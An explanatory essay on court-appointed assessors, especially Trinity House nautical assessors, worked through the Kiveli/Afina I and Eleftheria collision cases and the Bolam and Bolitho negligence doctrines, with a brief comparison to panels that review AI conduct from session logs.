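# Expert Assessors in Court and the Human Judgment of AI Conduct

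## What a court assessor does

An assessor is an expert whom a court appoints to advise the judge. Assessors are not witnesses for either side, and the parties normally cannot cross-examine them. In England the best-known assessors are experienced mariners who sit in shipping cases, where the judge must decide whether an officer handled a ship properly but may never have commanded one.

Courts need such advice because many rules of conduct require little more than proper care and don't spell out what a competent professional should do in a given situation. The international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" for ships, are an example. The Court of Appeal's *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited* (2026), a judgment about two bulk carriers that collided off Greece, sets out the main provisions. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out". Rule 8 requires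 a ship that acts to avoid a collision to do so in ample time and with due regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 2 preserves the duty to take whatever precautions "the ordinary practice of seamen" demands. None of these phrases specifies a distance or a number of minutes, so a court applying them must get that detail from another source.

An assessor tells the judge how a competent seaman would behave in the circumstances, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Porto Seguro Companhia de Seguros Gerais v. Belcan S.A.* (1996), a Canadian decision about a collision in the St Lawrence Seaway. The decision-maker, not the assessor, decides who was at fault. The decision-maker is the person or body that gives the binding verdict after hearing the experts, which in court is the judge.

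### The assessor beside other experts

Expert witnesses are more familiar in common-law courts than assessors. An expert witness gives evidence, usually for the party that called him or her, and the other party can question the witness. The Canadian federal court rules reproduced in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Porto Seguro Companhia de Seguros Gerais v. Belcan S.A.* (1997) contained the usual safeguards. A party had to file the expert's proposed evidence and serve it on the other side at least 30 days before the trial, and the expert had to be available at the trial for cross-examination.

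Two other arrangements lie between the expert witness and the assessor. English civil courts can direct the parties to share a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct and can question in writing. In the United States, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a federal judge to appoint an expert. The expert must tell the parties of any findings, and any party may question the expert under oath before trial or cross-examine the expert at trial. This expert is appointed by the court, as an assessor is, but is otherwise a witness.

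| Role | Who appoints | Who questions | Is the opinion evidence? | Does it bind the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor (England) | The court | The judge; normally no cross-examination | A nautical assessor's opinion is; other assessors may only help to weigh the parties' evidence | No |
| Expert witness | Usually one party | The other party, by cross-examination | Yes | No |
| Single joint expert (England) | The parties together, or the court if they cannot agree | Both parties, usually in writing | Yes | No |
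| Court-appointed expert (US federal courts) | The court | Any party, before or at the trial | Yes, when the expert testifies | No |

An assessor's role in relation to evidence varies because English law does not give assessors one fixed job. The Court of Appeal's *Steven Laidley v Metropolitan Housing Trust Ltd* (2025) confirmed that a judge who appoints an assessor has broad discretion about what help to ask for. Typically, the assessor helps the judge evaluate the parties' evidence. In *Laidley*, a social landlord wanted to evict a tenant whose persistent banging disturbed a neighbour. The tenant had a delusional disorder that counted as a disability, and two medical experts gave evidence about his condition. The assessor, Jill Tombs, was a long-serving lay member of the Employment Tribunals with experience of discrimination disputes. She instead helped the judge consider whether the landlord's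 treatment of the tenant was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

Nautical assessors do more than this. In the same judgment, the Court of Appeal described them as a long-standing special category who act as "Court-appointed experts" and are by default the only source of expert evidence, since the parties need the court's permission to call their own experts. When a judge asks a nautical assessor what a competent officer would have done, the answer may therefore be the only professional opinion the judge hears on the point. So nautical assessors are the more useful model for studying how experts work out what a vague duty requires.

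### Trinity House and the English rules

The history of court assessors is largely that of Trinity House, a corporation Henry VIII chartered in 1514 to supervise pilotage on the Thames and maintain an almshouse at Deptford. A new charter in 1604 fixed the number of its governing members, the Elder Brethren, at 31. According to *Trinity House of Deptford Transactions, 1609-35* (Harris, 1983), civil courts of the early seventeenth century commonly referred cases to experts for an opinion or for arbitration, and the chancery and admiralty courts frequently sent theirs to Trinity House. Most of these disputes concerned wages, damage to ships or maritime custom. In some, the Brethren acted as arbitrators, a larger role than advising a judge, and the parties did not always accept the referral or the result. *Trial by Jury and Trial with the Aid of Assessors* (1961) also dates the practice of seeking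 advice from the Trinity House masters to the beginning of that century, and says the first reported case to mention assessors was probably *The Ann of Mostein* in 1691.

This grew into the practice that Canada later inherited, in which the judge sat with two Elder Brethren who advised on technical matters of navigation and seamanship. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, their advice did not bind the judge, but judges usually followed it. For a time, Trinity House both supplied these advisers and drafted rules of conduct for ships. The modern collision regulations developed from the regulations it issued for sailing ships and steamships around 1840.

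Trinity House still lists attendance at the Admiralty Court among the duties of the Elder Brethren, who are usually master mariners or naval officers. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Nautical Assessors* lists two commodores and four captains, all recommended by Trinity House and approved by the head of the Scottish judiciary in 2009. Assessors need not be seafarers, however. In the St Lawrence case, a ship's captain and a naval architect helped the trial judge.

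Two provisions now govern the English practice. Rule 35.15 of the *Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, which covers assessors in general, requires an assessor to assist the court on a matter in which he or she has "skill and experience". The court decides the extent of the work and may ask for a written report, attendance at all or part of the trial, or both. If the assessor writes a report before the trial begins, the court must send each party a copy, and the parties may use it at the trial. Rule 61.13 is in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 61*, the part of the same rules that deals with shipping claims. It allows but does not require the court to sit with assessors in collision claims and other claims that raise issues of navigation or seamanship. In discrimination claims like Mr Laidley's, however, the Equality Act 2010 obliges a county court judge to appoint an assessor unless there are good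 reasons not to.

Before appointing an assessor under Rule 35.15, the court must notify the parties in writing of the proposed assessor's name, the matter on which it wants help, and the assessor's qualifications to help. A party may then object to the person or the qualifications. This check is modest, but its timing is useful because parties can object before anyone knows what the assessor thinks of the case.

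An assessor reads the same papers as the judge, attends the same hearing and discusses the case with the judge. The fee scale reflects this work. Baker (2026), in *Practice Note (Admiralty: Assessors' Remuneration)*, set the normal fee at £940 for a full day in court from 1 July 2026. Assessors can also charge £188 an hour for reading the papers, up to £940 a day and for no longer than the judge's allotted reading time. The fee is £470 for consulting the court on a day without a hearing and £235 for returning to hear a judgment delivered later. The court appoints the assessor, but the claimant or appellant pays the fee at first and may later recover it from another party.

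Outside shipping, the use of assessors has spread less than some judges hoped. Lord Thomas, then the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, argued in a 2017 lecture for greater use of assessors in financial and commercial disputes. The law firm Stewarts' *Why are assessors and judicial assistants not more widely used* discussed his suggestion and why so few courts had acted on it.

### Negligence and what could be known at the time

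When an assessor says what a competent person would have done, the case is usually about negligence. Negligence is, roughly, a failure to take the care the law requires, which causes harm to someone who was owed that care. To decide whether someone was negligent, a court judges their conduct against a standard of care or skill. For professionals, this is usually the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession, not the best member, and the standard is no lower for a novice or a tired officer. In the Greek collision case, the nautical assessor at the trial advised on what "a reasonably competent Officer of the Watch", the officer in charge of the ship's navigation at the time, would have seen and how that officer would have understood it.

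The standard is based on what a person could have known when they acted. The classic illustration is an English case, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947 two hospital patients became paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and some of the phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors knew of this danger by the time the case came to court, but not in 1947. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the judges found no negligence.

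The words "could have known" excuse ignorance of facts that were out of reach, but not of facts that ordinary care would have revealed. In the Greek case, as the Court of Appeal recounts it, the trial judge accepted that those on a ship can know only what they can see of the other vessel's lights, not what those on the other vessel see. But he also held that the chief officer of one ship would have seen the other ship if he had kept a proper look-out, so his ignorance was no excuse. To apply the principle, a court has to work out what a careful officer on that bridge would have known, minute by minute, even though no one may actually have known it.

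The court's record contains much more than the officer on watch knew at the time. The Ministry of Justice rules require each party to a collision claim to disclose any electronic track data in its control, such as the recording from a ship's voyage data recorder, generally within 21 days after the defendant formally acknowledges the claim. This data is very good evidence of where the ships went. It also lets an assessor follow both tracks to the point of impact, while the officer knew only the track so far and had to guess the rest.

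An assessor working from such a record can make two errors that psychologists have studied in experiments. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was, so an assessor may believe that any competent officer would have seen the collision coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, and it can affect even an assessor who has estimated the original risk correctly.

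### Panels that judge AI conduct

Panels that judge the conduct of advanced AI systems now have a similar task. They read the record of a model's actions, such as the messages it wrote and the commands it ran, and decide whether those actions were acceptable. Here too, the instructions are often general, and the panel judges after the event, when its members may know how it ended.

The two activities share five parts: a question, a standard, a record, an opinion and a decision. In a collision trial, the question might be whether an officer should have turned to starboard ten minutes earlier. The standard is the reasonably competent officer, and the record consists of the track data and the testimony. The assessor gives an opinion, and the judge decides. For an AI system, the question might be whether the model should have asked its user before deleting a set of files. The standard might be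 a document from the developer on how its models should behave, and the record would be the session log. The panel's members give their opinions, and the decision may be made by them or by someone else, such as the developer, a regulator or a court. The panel's instructions should specify who decides before its members open the log, because a person giving advice answers a different question from a person giving a binding verdict.

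## One case from question to verdict: the Kiveli and the Afina I

The two bulk carriers in the Greek collision case were the Kiveli and the Afina I. The Kiveli, 194 metres long, was carrying rock phosphate from Casablanca to Bulgaria. The Afina I, 139 metres long, was taking iron from the Black Sea to Bilbao. They met near a busy strait off the south coast of Greece, travelling in almost opposite directions. At 06:01 on 13 March 2021, before sunrise but in good visibility, the Kiveli's bow struck the Afina I's port (left-hand) side at about a right angle. There were no casualties, but the ships stayed locked together for 20 days.

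The owners of each ship sued the owners of the other. In *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited*, the trial judge, Mr Justice Bryan (2025), could follow the ships' approach almost second by second, because both ships had recorded it and the parties agreed on most of the facts.

At 05:39, 22 minutes before the collision, the ships were about 8.7 nautical miles apart. If neither had turned, they would have passed starboard to starboard (right side to right side) with about 400 metres between them. The Kiveli's chief officer was alone on the bridge because the master had given the lookouts the night off. At about 05:47 and 05:53 he made two small turns to port, 3 degrees in all, to give the Afina I "a little more room".

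The Afina I's chief officer expected the Kiveli to turn to starboard instead. At 05:54 he flashed a signal lamp at it and got no reply, and shortly before 05:56 he began turning to starboard himself. Until then the ships had been on track to pass about 480 metres apart, and his turn cut that distance to almost nothing. When he called the Kiveli by radio at 05:59, its chief officer replied that he was turning to port. The Afina I's officer answered "no port side", but the Kiveli kept turning hard to port. If the Kiveli had held its course, the ships would have missed each other by about 66 metres.

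### The head-on rule and the crossing rule

The dispute was mainly about which of two collision rules applied. Rule 14, the head-on rule, covers two ships under power that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses and risk colliding. Both must turn to starboard so they pass port to port.

At night an officer can recognise a head-on meeting from the other ship's lights. A large ship shows two white masthead lights, one behind the other, with a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side. Under the rule, the meeting is head-on if the other ship is "ahead or nearly ahead" and its white lights are in line or nearly in line "and/or" both coloured lights are visible. An officer in any doubt must assume it is head-on.

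Under Rule 15, the crossing rule, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. Rule 17 requires the other ship to keep its course and speed at first. That ship may act if the first ship fails to, but it should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side if it can avoid doing so.

The choice mattered because the Afina I, until it began its own turn, had the Kiveli slightly to starboard and so had to give way if the ships were crossing. The Kiveli's owners argued that the Afina I had failed to give way and was wholly to blame. They also argued that the ships would have passed safely if the Afina I had not turned, and that the Kiveli's officer made his last turn as an understandable reaction to sudden danger.

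In a head-on situation, both ships should have turned to starboard. The Afina I did so, though late, but the Kiveli turned to port. The Afina I's owners therefore argued that the Kiveli should bear all the blame, or at least 80% of it.

Neither rule specifies how many degrees from exactly opposite still counts as "nearly" opposite. At 05:39 the difference was 7 degrees. In an earlier case, a judge had found two ships with a difference of 17 degrees to be clearly crossing, while a textbook Bryan consulted put the limit for a head-on meeting at about 5 or 6 degrees. The Kiveli and the Afina I were close enough to that limit for a mariner's opinion to be useful.

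### Five steps, from November to May

The judge sat with one assessor, Commodore Robert Dorey, an Elder Brother of Trinity House. To obtain his advice, the judge followed the Admiralty Court's usual procedure, which comes from Gross (2005) in *Global Mariner (Owners) v Atlantic Crusader (Owners)*, a case about a collision on the Orinoco River. Bryan applied it in five steps.

| Step | The Kiveli case |
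|---|---|
| 1. The parties' barristers make submissions on what the judge should ask the assessor | Trial on 5, 6 and 7 November 2024; the barristers agreed on almost all the questions |
| 2. The judge settles the questions and sends them to the assessor in writing | 27 November 2024 |
| 3. The assessor answers in writing, and the court sends both sides a copy | 29 January 2025 |
| 4. The parties comment on the answers | 19 and 20 February 2025; comments on each other's comments on 6 and 7 March; further submissions on 12 and 14 March |
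| 5. The judge decides whether to ask the assessor for more advice, then gives judgment | No further questions; judgment on 16 May 2025 |

Steps 3 and 4 let the parties respond to advice that would otherwise reach the judge in private. In this case they had three exchanges in just over three weeks. Dorey took no part in them. The judge saw no need to go back to him, so the judge alone dealt with the parties' criticisms of the answers.

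### What the assessor knew

Dorey attended the trial, where the Kiveli's chief officer was the only witness to testify in person. The judge sent Dorey the questions along with a statement of facts that the parties had agreed that day and a corrected table of navigation data. The table gave both ships' courses, speeds and relative positions every 15 seconds, starting an hour before the collision. One question also referred Dorey to an animated plot of the two tracks, and another to passages from the chief officer's written statement and cross-examination.

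He therefore knew about the collision, and how it had happened, before he answered any questions. The court did not try to hide this, and doing so would have been hard. The last question, for example, was what the Kiveli's officer should have done after he saw the Afina I turning, three or four minutes before the impact, and whether that would have prevented the collision.

Dorey did warn the judge that his calculation of the angles between the ships was "a mathematical analysis post the event", and that officers do not routinely make such calculations on the bridge. He added that tenths of a degree are too fine for a ship's compass or for a person taking a bearing by eye. These warnings were about the precision of the data. He did not discuss whether knowing the outcome might have affected his opinion of what a competent officer would have noticed or done.

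### Five of the 17 questions

An annex to the judgment contains all 17 questions with Dorey's answers. Some questions were about facts, such as whether the Kiveli had room to turn, and others were about what a "reasonably competent mariner" would have thought or done. These five areas of advice most influenced the result or best show how he reasoned.

**Was each ship "ahead or nearly ahead" of the other?** Question 3 covered seven moments between 05:31 and 05:55. Dorey counted a ship as ahead or nearly ahead if it was within about 5 degrees of the bow on either side. Seen from the Kiveli, the Afina I was broadly within that arc at all seven moments. Seen from the Afina I, the Kiveli was 4.9 degrees to starboard at 05:39, 5.6 degrees at 05:45 and 9.3 degrees at 05:55. By the end, he said, an officer on the Afina I would have described the Kiveli as "fine to starboard", meaning a little to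 the right of straight ahead. He cited no source for the 5 degrees and presented it as what a competent officer would see.

In answer to Question 7, Dorey said that a competent mariner would not consider a quarter of a nautical mile a safe passing distance. Dorey put the minimum in that place and traffic at half a nautical mile, or about 930 metres, which would let each ship make its intentions clear, though this was not a strict figure. The judge read the authorities to mean that a safe distance in good visibility and open water was at least half a mile and more likely a mile. The Kiveli's standing orders required three miles in good visibility.

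**Was it right for the Kiveli to make small turns to port?** Dorey answered no to Question 6, under either rule. He inferred from the turns that the Kiveli's officer himself thought the gap too small, and so must have seen a risk of collision. That risk called for a large turn to starboard, which the other ship could easily see. Dorey commented that "it is unfortunately not uncommon to see vessels 'nibble' to port", but he did not accept common practice as the standard of conduct. He called the habit poor seamanship because it works only if the other ship also ignores the rules. If the other officer obeys the head-on rule and turns to starboard, the two ships turn towards each other, as these two eventually did.

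Questions 14 and 15 concerned the Afina I, which had turned the right way. Dorey criticised its turn too, calling it "slightly stilted" and too late. The Afina I should have turned before it first crossed the Kiveli's bow, which the judge put at 05:47:30, about eight minutes before it actually turned. Turning back across the bow at such short range was not good seamanship. If the Kiveli had not turned to port, the ships would have passed clear, but not at a safe distance. Dorey said the Afina I's turn breached three parts of Rule 8, the general rule on avoiding collisions.

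In answer to Question 17, Dorey said that when the Afina I turned, the Kiveli should have immediately turned to starboard with maximum rudder and given one short blast on the whistle. The ships would then have passed clear, though still not at a safe distance. Asked whether his answer depended on which rule applied, he said it did not.

### How the judge used the answers

Bryan rejected none of the 17 answers and expressly accepted most. He corrected or qualified several, usually after one side had objected.

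The most important qualification concerned Question 1, which asked whether there was a risk of collision at 05:39. Dorey said there was, because the compass bearing of each ship from the other had barely changed over the previous 38 minutes. Under Rule 7, an officer who sees a steady bearing must treat the ships as at risk of colliding. The Kiveli's owners tried to use this reasoning in their favour, arguing that if a steady bearing was enough, the risk had existed since 05:01, when the ships were more than 23 miles apart.

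The judge accepted Dorey's conclusion but not that it depended on the bearing alone. There was no evidence that the ships could see each other at 05:01, when they were on course to pass nearly four miles apart. By 05:39 they were in sight of each other, on nearly opposite courses and due to pass about a fifth of a mile apart. The owners' objection failed, but it led the judge to give fuller reasons than the assessor had.

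The Kiveli's owners also objected to a figure in Dorey's table of courses. He had recorded the courses at 05:31 as 12.1 degrees from exactly opposite. The owners said the correct figure was 6.3 degrees, and the judge agreed that they appeared to be right. The correction did not help them, because it meant the courses were closer to exactly opposite than Dorey had thought.

The judge was also careful about answers that went beyond seamanship. In answering Question 10, on when any head-on situation had begun and what each ship should have done, Dorey interpreted Rule 14 and relied on the Afina I officer's account of the lights he had seen. The judge noted that the meaning of the rule and the evidence were matters for the court. He reached the same conclusion as Dorey on his own reading of the rule, but declined to find exactly which coloured lights the officer had seen at that distance.

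The judge also softened one criticism. Dorey had said that the start of the Afina I's turn would have been hard to notice on radar. But the Kiveli's officer said he had noticed it, and the judge thought this took "much of the sting" out of the point.

With these adjustments, the answers supported the judgment in four stages:

1. A quarter of a mile was not a safe distance, so the risk of collision existed well before the Afina I turned. This disposed of the argument that its turn had created the danger.
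2. The ships were nearly ahead of each other on nearly opposite courses, so the head-on rule applied from 05:39 and both ships should have turned to starboard.
3. The Kiveli's turns to port were wrong under either rule. The judge refused to excuse the last one as a decision made in "the agony of the moment", because the officer had had 22 minutes in which to act properly.
4. The Afina I turned the right way but too late, so it was partly at fault.

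### From four times the fault to 80:20

The judge then had to divide the liability. Section 187 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes each ship liable in proportion to its fault. A judge considers how blameworthy each ship's faults were and how much they contributed to the collision and the damage, rather than just counting them. Judges usually ask how many times greater one ship's fault was than the other's.

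Bryan held the Kiveli four times as responsible as the Afina I, which splits liability 80% to 20%. The Kiveli had kept a poor look-out, had never made the turn to starboard that the head-on rule required, and had finally turned into the other ship. His main criticism of the Afina I was that it turned too late, a point Dorey had also made. He also found smaller faults, such as its failure to use sound signals.

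The assessor's advice explains much of this result, but the judge's view of how blameworthy the Kiveli was also came from the chief officer's testimony and the bridge recordings. The officer admitted that he would disregard the collision rules when he thought it appropriate, and that he had been willing to pass at a distance he knew was unsafe. About an hour before the collision, the microphones picked up what sounded like videos of children playing, and during the last ten minutes they picked up the officer singing.

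None of the 17 questions put to Dorey was about how to divide the blame, and he did not suggest a figure. His answers help explain why the Kiveli was much more at fault, but neither they nor the judgment contains a calculation showing why it was four times as much at fault rather than three or five. The judge described apportionment as a broad exercise that a court should approach with common sense.

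The Kiveli's owners appealed. Lord Justice Popplewell gave them permission to argue about the meaning of the collision rules, but not to challenge the 80:20 split on its own. He thought the split was clearly within the range open to the trial judge.

The owners also argued that "nearly ahead" must mean within 3 degrees, because a ship's coloured side lights may remain visible up to 3 degrees across its bow. That reading would have undermined Dorey's 5-degree arc. At 05:39 the Kiveli was 4.9 degrees off the Afina I's bow, just inside Dorey's arc but well outside the owners'. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the rule is loosely worded and contains no such angle. The court did not adopt 5 degrees as the limit either, so Dorey's figure remained advice about what a competent officer would have seen that morning.

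The court also agreed with Bryan that the head-on rule, once it applies, continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed. It dismissed the appeal on 11 March 2026. Two new assessors had attended the hearing, but the judges asked them no questions. Lord Justice Coulson added comments on when an appeal needs assessors.

The 80:20 split therefore stood, although the Court of Appeal had not reviewed it. In a separate ruling on the day of his main judgment, Bryan had said that he would have divided liability the same way even if the ships had been crossing. He could say this partly because he had asked Dorey about both possibilities. Question 10 assumed the ships were meeting head-on and Question 11 assumed they were crossing, so Bryan already had professional advice on the Kiveli's conduct under the crossing rule, which its owners preferred.

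## How experts make a general duty specific after the event

Commodore Dorey told the judge that the minimum safe passing distance was half a nautical mile, a figure that the collision rules do not contain. An earlier case shows more clearly how a general duty becomes a number, because the judge printed his short questions next to the answers.

On 6 June 2004 two bulk carriers, the Eleftheria and the Hakki Deval, collided in poor visibility about 15 miles off the Algerian coast. Steel (2006) decided the case, *Eleftheria and Hakki Deval*, with the help of two Elder Brethren of Trinity House, Captain Ian Gibb and Captain Nigel Pryke. Each ship had picked up the other by radar at about 8 miles, some 23 minutes before the collision. On their courses at that point, they would have passed port to port, about three-tenths of a mile apart. The Eleftheria's officer wrongly thought the other ship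 was to starboard and turned a little to port to widen the gap. The Hakki Deval then turned a little to starboard, which put the ships on a collision course. Neither crew tracked the other ship properly after that, and neither saw it until moments before the impact.

The collision rules required a safe speed and good seamanship. After the trial, those words had a much more exact meaning for these two ships.

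| General duty | What the court required | What the ships did |
|---|---|---|
| A speed that is safe in all the circumstances | About 10 knots, at the latest 15 minutes before the collision | The Eleftheria kept to 13 knots |
| Good seamanship in the Eleftheria's first turn | At least 30 degrees to starboard | 12 degrees to port |
| Good seamanship in the Hakki Deval's first turn | At least 30 degrees, if it turned at all | About 15 degrees to starboard |
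| Good seamanship as the ships closed | Vigorous action to slow down at about 2 miles | Neither lost any significant speed |

Steel had asked only whether the Eleftheria's speed was excessive and whether each ship's turn was in accordance with good seamanship. The assessors could have answered yes or no, but they volunteered the 10 knots and the 30 degrees. The Eleftheria's owners had already conceded that her speed was excessive, so on that question the assessors added only the number and the deadline. They explained that the ship was in a busy traffic lane in reduced visibility, but they gave no calculation or source for either figure. The demand to slow down at 2 miles came from Steel himself, and the assessors agreed with it when he asked them.

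Steel held the Eleftheria two-thirds to blame, mainly for its speed and partly for its turn to port. The assessors' figures let him measure how far each ship had fallen short, but he did not calculate the shares of blame from them.

Nobody on either bridge could have known that the deadline was 15 minutes before the collision. But the assessors also described that moment as an officer would have seen it, with the other ship 5 miles away and on a collision course, and a careful officer could have learned both facts from the radar. If an expert can state a demand only by counting back from the accident, no one could have complied with it at the time.

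### What is usual, what is required and what the expert would do

Suppose Steel had asked what speed a competent officer would have ordered. One assessor might answer with the speed ships usually go in that lane in fog. Another might calculate how quickly the ship needed to be able to stop, and a third might consider what he would have ordered himself. All three could write "about 10 knots", and the judge could not tell whether the figure reflected a habit, a requirement or a personal preference.

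Oliver (1979) separated these kinds of evidence in *Midland Bank v. Hett, Stubbs & Kemp*. A farmer's son had an option to buy his father's farm, but the family's solicitors failed to register it, and the father transferred the land to someone else. The son had later consulted the firm about the tax consequences of using the option, and part of the dispute was whether the solicitor should have checked then that the firm had registered it. One experienced solicitor testified that he would have checked, while three others, called by the defendants, said it would not have occurred to them.

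Oliver was willing to hear evidence of an accepted practice in the profession. He thought a witness's opinion of what he would have done was "of little assistance to the court". He also doubted that a witness could give an opinion on what the solicitor's duty was, because the court had to decide that question. None of the four had shown that a general practice existed. Oliver then applied the standard of the reasonably competent practitioner, rather than a "particularly meticulous and conscientious" one, and found that the request for tax advice had not obliged the solicitor to check.

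His warning about meticulous practitioners applies to assessors too. An experienced Elder Brother may be more careful than a merely competent officer. If he bases his answers on his own habits, he raises the standard of conduct without anyone having decided to.

Later judges were less strict than Oliver about opinions on the duty itself. isurv's *Routestone Ltd v Minories Finance Ltd* summarises a case about the marketing of a commercial property, in which the judge let valuers say whether estate agents had used reasonable care. He said that "what really matters in most cases is the reasons given for the opinion". It is sensible to treat assessors the same way, since a judge can hardly avoid asking them what good seamanship required. By this standard the Eleftheria answers have a weakness, because the assessors' reasons explain why the ship should have slowed down and turned to starboard,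 but not why the turn had to be 30 degrees rather than 20.

Even an expert who tries to describe usual practice may describe recommended practice instead. In *Statistics, Not Experts*, Meadow and Sunstein (2001) tested this with bacterial meningitis, an infection in which a child generally does better the sooner antibiotics start. They asked 77 specialists at a medical meeting to estimate the median time between a child's arrival in the emergency room and the first dose. The median estimate was 46 minutes among emergency doctors and 80 among infectious disease specialists. Hospital records for 93 children at two Chicago centres showed a median of 120 minutes.

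Some of the specialists worked outside those two centres and may have described faster hospitals. But published records of another 200 children, in South Carolina and California, gave similar medians of 114 to 126 minutes. The doctors were answering an anonymous questionnaire and had no client to please. In court, the error could be serious because a doctor who took 90 minutes would look slow if an expert testified that 46 was usual, even though the typical case in the records took longer.

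An expert who testifies years later also has to remember what the usual practice was at the time of the events. Meadow, Bell and Sunstein (2003), in *Statistics, Not Memories*, traced the use of steroids for women at risk of giving birth prematurely. In published reports, the rate was 8% in 1985, 20% in 1990, 52% in 1995 and 75% in 2000. An obstetrician who withheld the drugs was therefore following the usual practice in 1985 but not in 2000.

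Records would correct both errors, but they cannot show that the usual practice was good enough. Dorey condemned small turns to port in the Kiveli case even though he said they were common. Meadow and Sunstein note that courts in negligence cases generally treat custom as informative but not decisive. Their classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another maritime case, in which an American appeal court held that following the custom of a trade does not rule out negligence.

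### The disagreement that Bolam allows

English law gives professional practice much more weight when a patient sues a doctor. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021) recounts the leading case, which began in 1954 when John Bolam entered a London psychiatric hospital with depression. He suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle-relaxing drug. At the time, doctors disagreed about whether to use such drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

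Under this rule, known as the Bolam test, a court can find that two doctors who would have made opposite choices both met the standard of conduct. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023), a UK Supreme Court decision, illustrates this. Neil McCulloch died in 2012, aged 39, after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. A cardiologist who saw him four days earlier had not prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs, because he told her he was not in pain and she had no clear diagnosis.

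At the trial, an expert for the family said it was usual to prescribe the drugs even to patients without pain, since reducing the inflammation would reduce the fluid. The health board's expert saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain, and thought McCulloch's stomach symptoms were a reason to avoid them. Another of the family's own experts accepted that practice could vary. The trial judge found that both positions had logical support, so he could not choose the one he preferred, and the claim about the drugs failed. The Supreme Court upheld that result.

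With one assessor and no expert witnesses, the judge would not have known that the profession was divided, which was the fact that decided the real case. If the assessor had agreed with the first expert, the judge would have learned that competent cardiologists prescribe the drugs and that this one had not. If the assessor had agreed with the second, the judge would have seen nothing to criticise.

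This is close to what happened in the Eleftheria case. Both sides had obtained expert reports on seamanship with the court's permission. Steel excluded the reports at trial because nautical assessors normally take the place of such experts, but he let the barristers use the experts' comments in argument. If one of those experts thought a 20-degree turn was acceptable, his opinion would have reached the judge only as a barrister's submission, against the advice of two Elder Brethren.

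One reason to allow less disagreement at sea than in a hospital is that officers on approaching ships have to guess what each other will do, which cardiologists usually don't. Two officers could each follow a respectable practice and collide because the practices differ. The Honourable Company of Master Mariners' *Good Seamanship and Navigation Practice* (2021), summarising the Supreme Court's reasoning in the case of The Ever Smart, explains that unspecified "seamanlike" action is therefore more dangerous than a clear rule about which ship must give way.

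That is a good argument for a single answer on which way to turn. It is much weaker for the size of a turn or the exact speed, because a ship that turns 25 degrees to starboard does not defeat the plans of an officer on another ship who expects 30. On questions of degree, a judge could keep some of Bolam's tolerance by asking the assessor first what the officer should have done, and then what is the least that a responsible body of mariners would have accepted. The words "no less than 30°" may have been an answer to the second question, but we can't tell from the judgment because Steel asked neither question.

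*Bolam* can excuse a bad habit because others in the profession share it. The House of Lords set a limit on this in *Bolitho* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two attacks of breathing trouble in hospital, and no doctor came. He then had a third and suffered brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. According to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the Lords held that a doctor can be liable despite professional support if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible". Hamblen and Burrows state the limit more narrowly, saying that a court may in a rare case reject an opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis.

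Judges have to test the expert's reasons, but they cannot reject an opinion just because they find another one more persuasive. In *Bolitho* itself, this test did not change the outcome. The Lords found the defence's medical opinion logical, as Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes, and the family lost.

Other parts of medical law defer less to the profession. In the United Kingdom, the Bolam test does not govern what doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks, because deciding which risks to run is the patient's right and not a matter of medical skill. In the United States, the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, revised its account of medical negligence in 2024. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), the new version allows juries in some cases to override customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards, though many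 courts will continue to rely heavily on custom for now.

### Is it fair to apply a figure that nobody had?

The assessors chose the 10 knots and the 30 degrees for this case more than two years after the collision. No rule contained either figure, so the officer on the Eleftheria could not have looked them up. *Collisions* (2026), an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson about the Kiveli judgment, asks whether courts should assess mariners against "standards unavailable to them in practice".

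The firm mainly objects to courts' detailed readings of the collision rules. No one amends the rules to reflect English judgments, and no one has to teach the judgments to serving officers, who have no compulsory continuing training. A court in another country may read the same rule differently. The firm also contrasts the Kiveli judgment with another recent English decision on the head-on and crossing rules. The objection is stronger for an assessor's figure, because a diligent officer could in theory read every past judgment but could not read advice that did not yet exist.

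This objection matters more when the conduct was close to the standard. The Eleftheria turned the wrong way and kept up a speed that its owners would not defend. If the assessors had said 11 knots and 20 degrees, Steel would have had the same reasons to blame it. The Kiveli's officer likewise knew that his intended passing distance was unsafe. The objection would be much stronger for a ship that slowed to 11 knots and turned 25 degrees to starboard, because whether that was a fault or good seamanship would depend only on the numbers the assessors chose.

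One reply is that nobody could have written the figures down in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who make rules have two "handicaps", which *Hart on Judicial Discretion* discusses. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they would want in the situations they fail to foresee. In the case of the two ships off Algeria, a fixed limit of 10 knots in poor visibility would not have slowed the Hakki Deval, which was already travelling at a safe 8 knots. The same limit might be too fast for a ship in a crowded harbour approach. This is a good reason for having a general duty, but it does not show that it is fair to blame an officer for misjudging what the duty required.

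To make a general duty specific after the event, courts have to assume that competent officers already know roughly what it requires, even if they have never put it into numbers. A trained officer should not need a table to know that 13 knots is too fast when he cannot see the other ship. Hart made a similar assumption about law in general. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that general standards work because people have a "widely diffused capacity" to recognise the acts and circumstances they cover.

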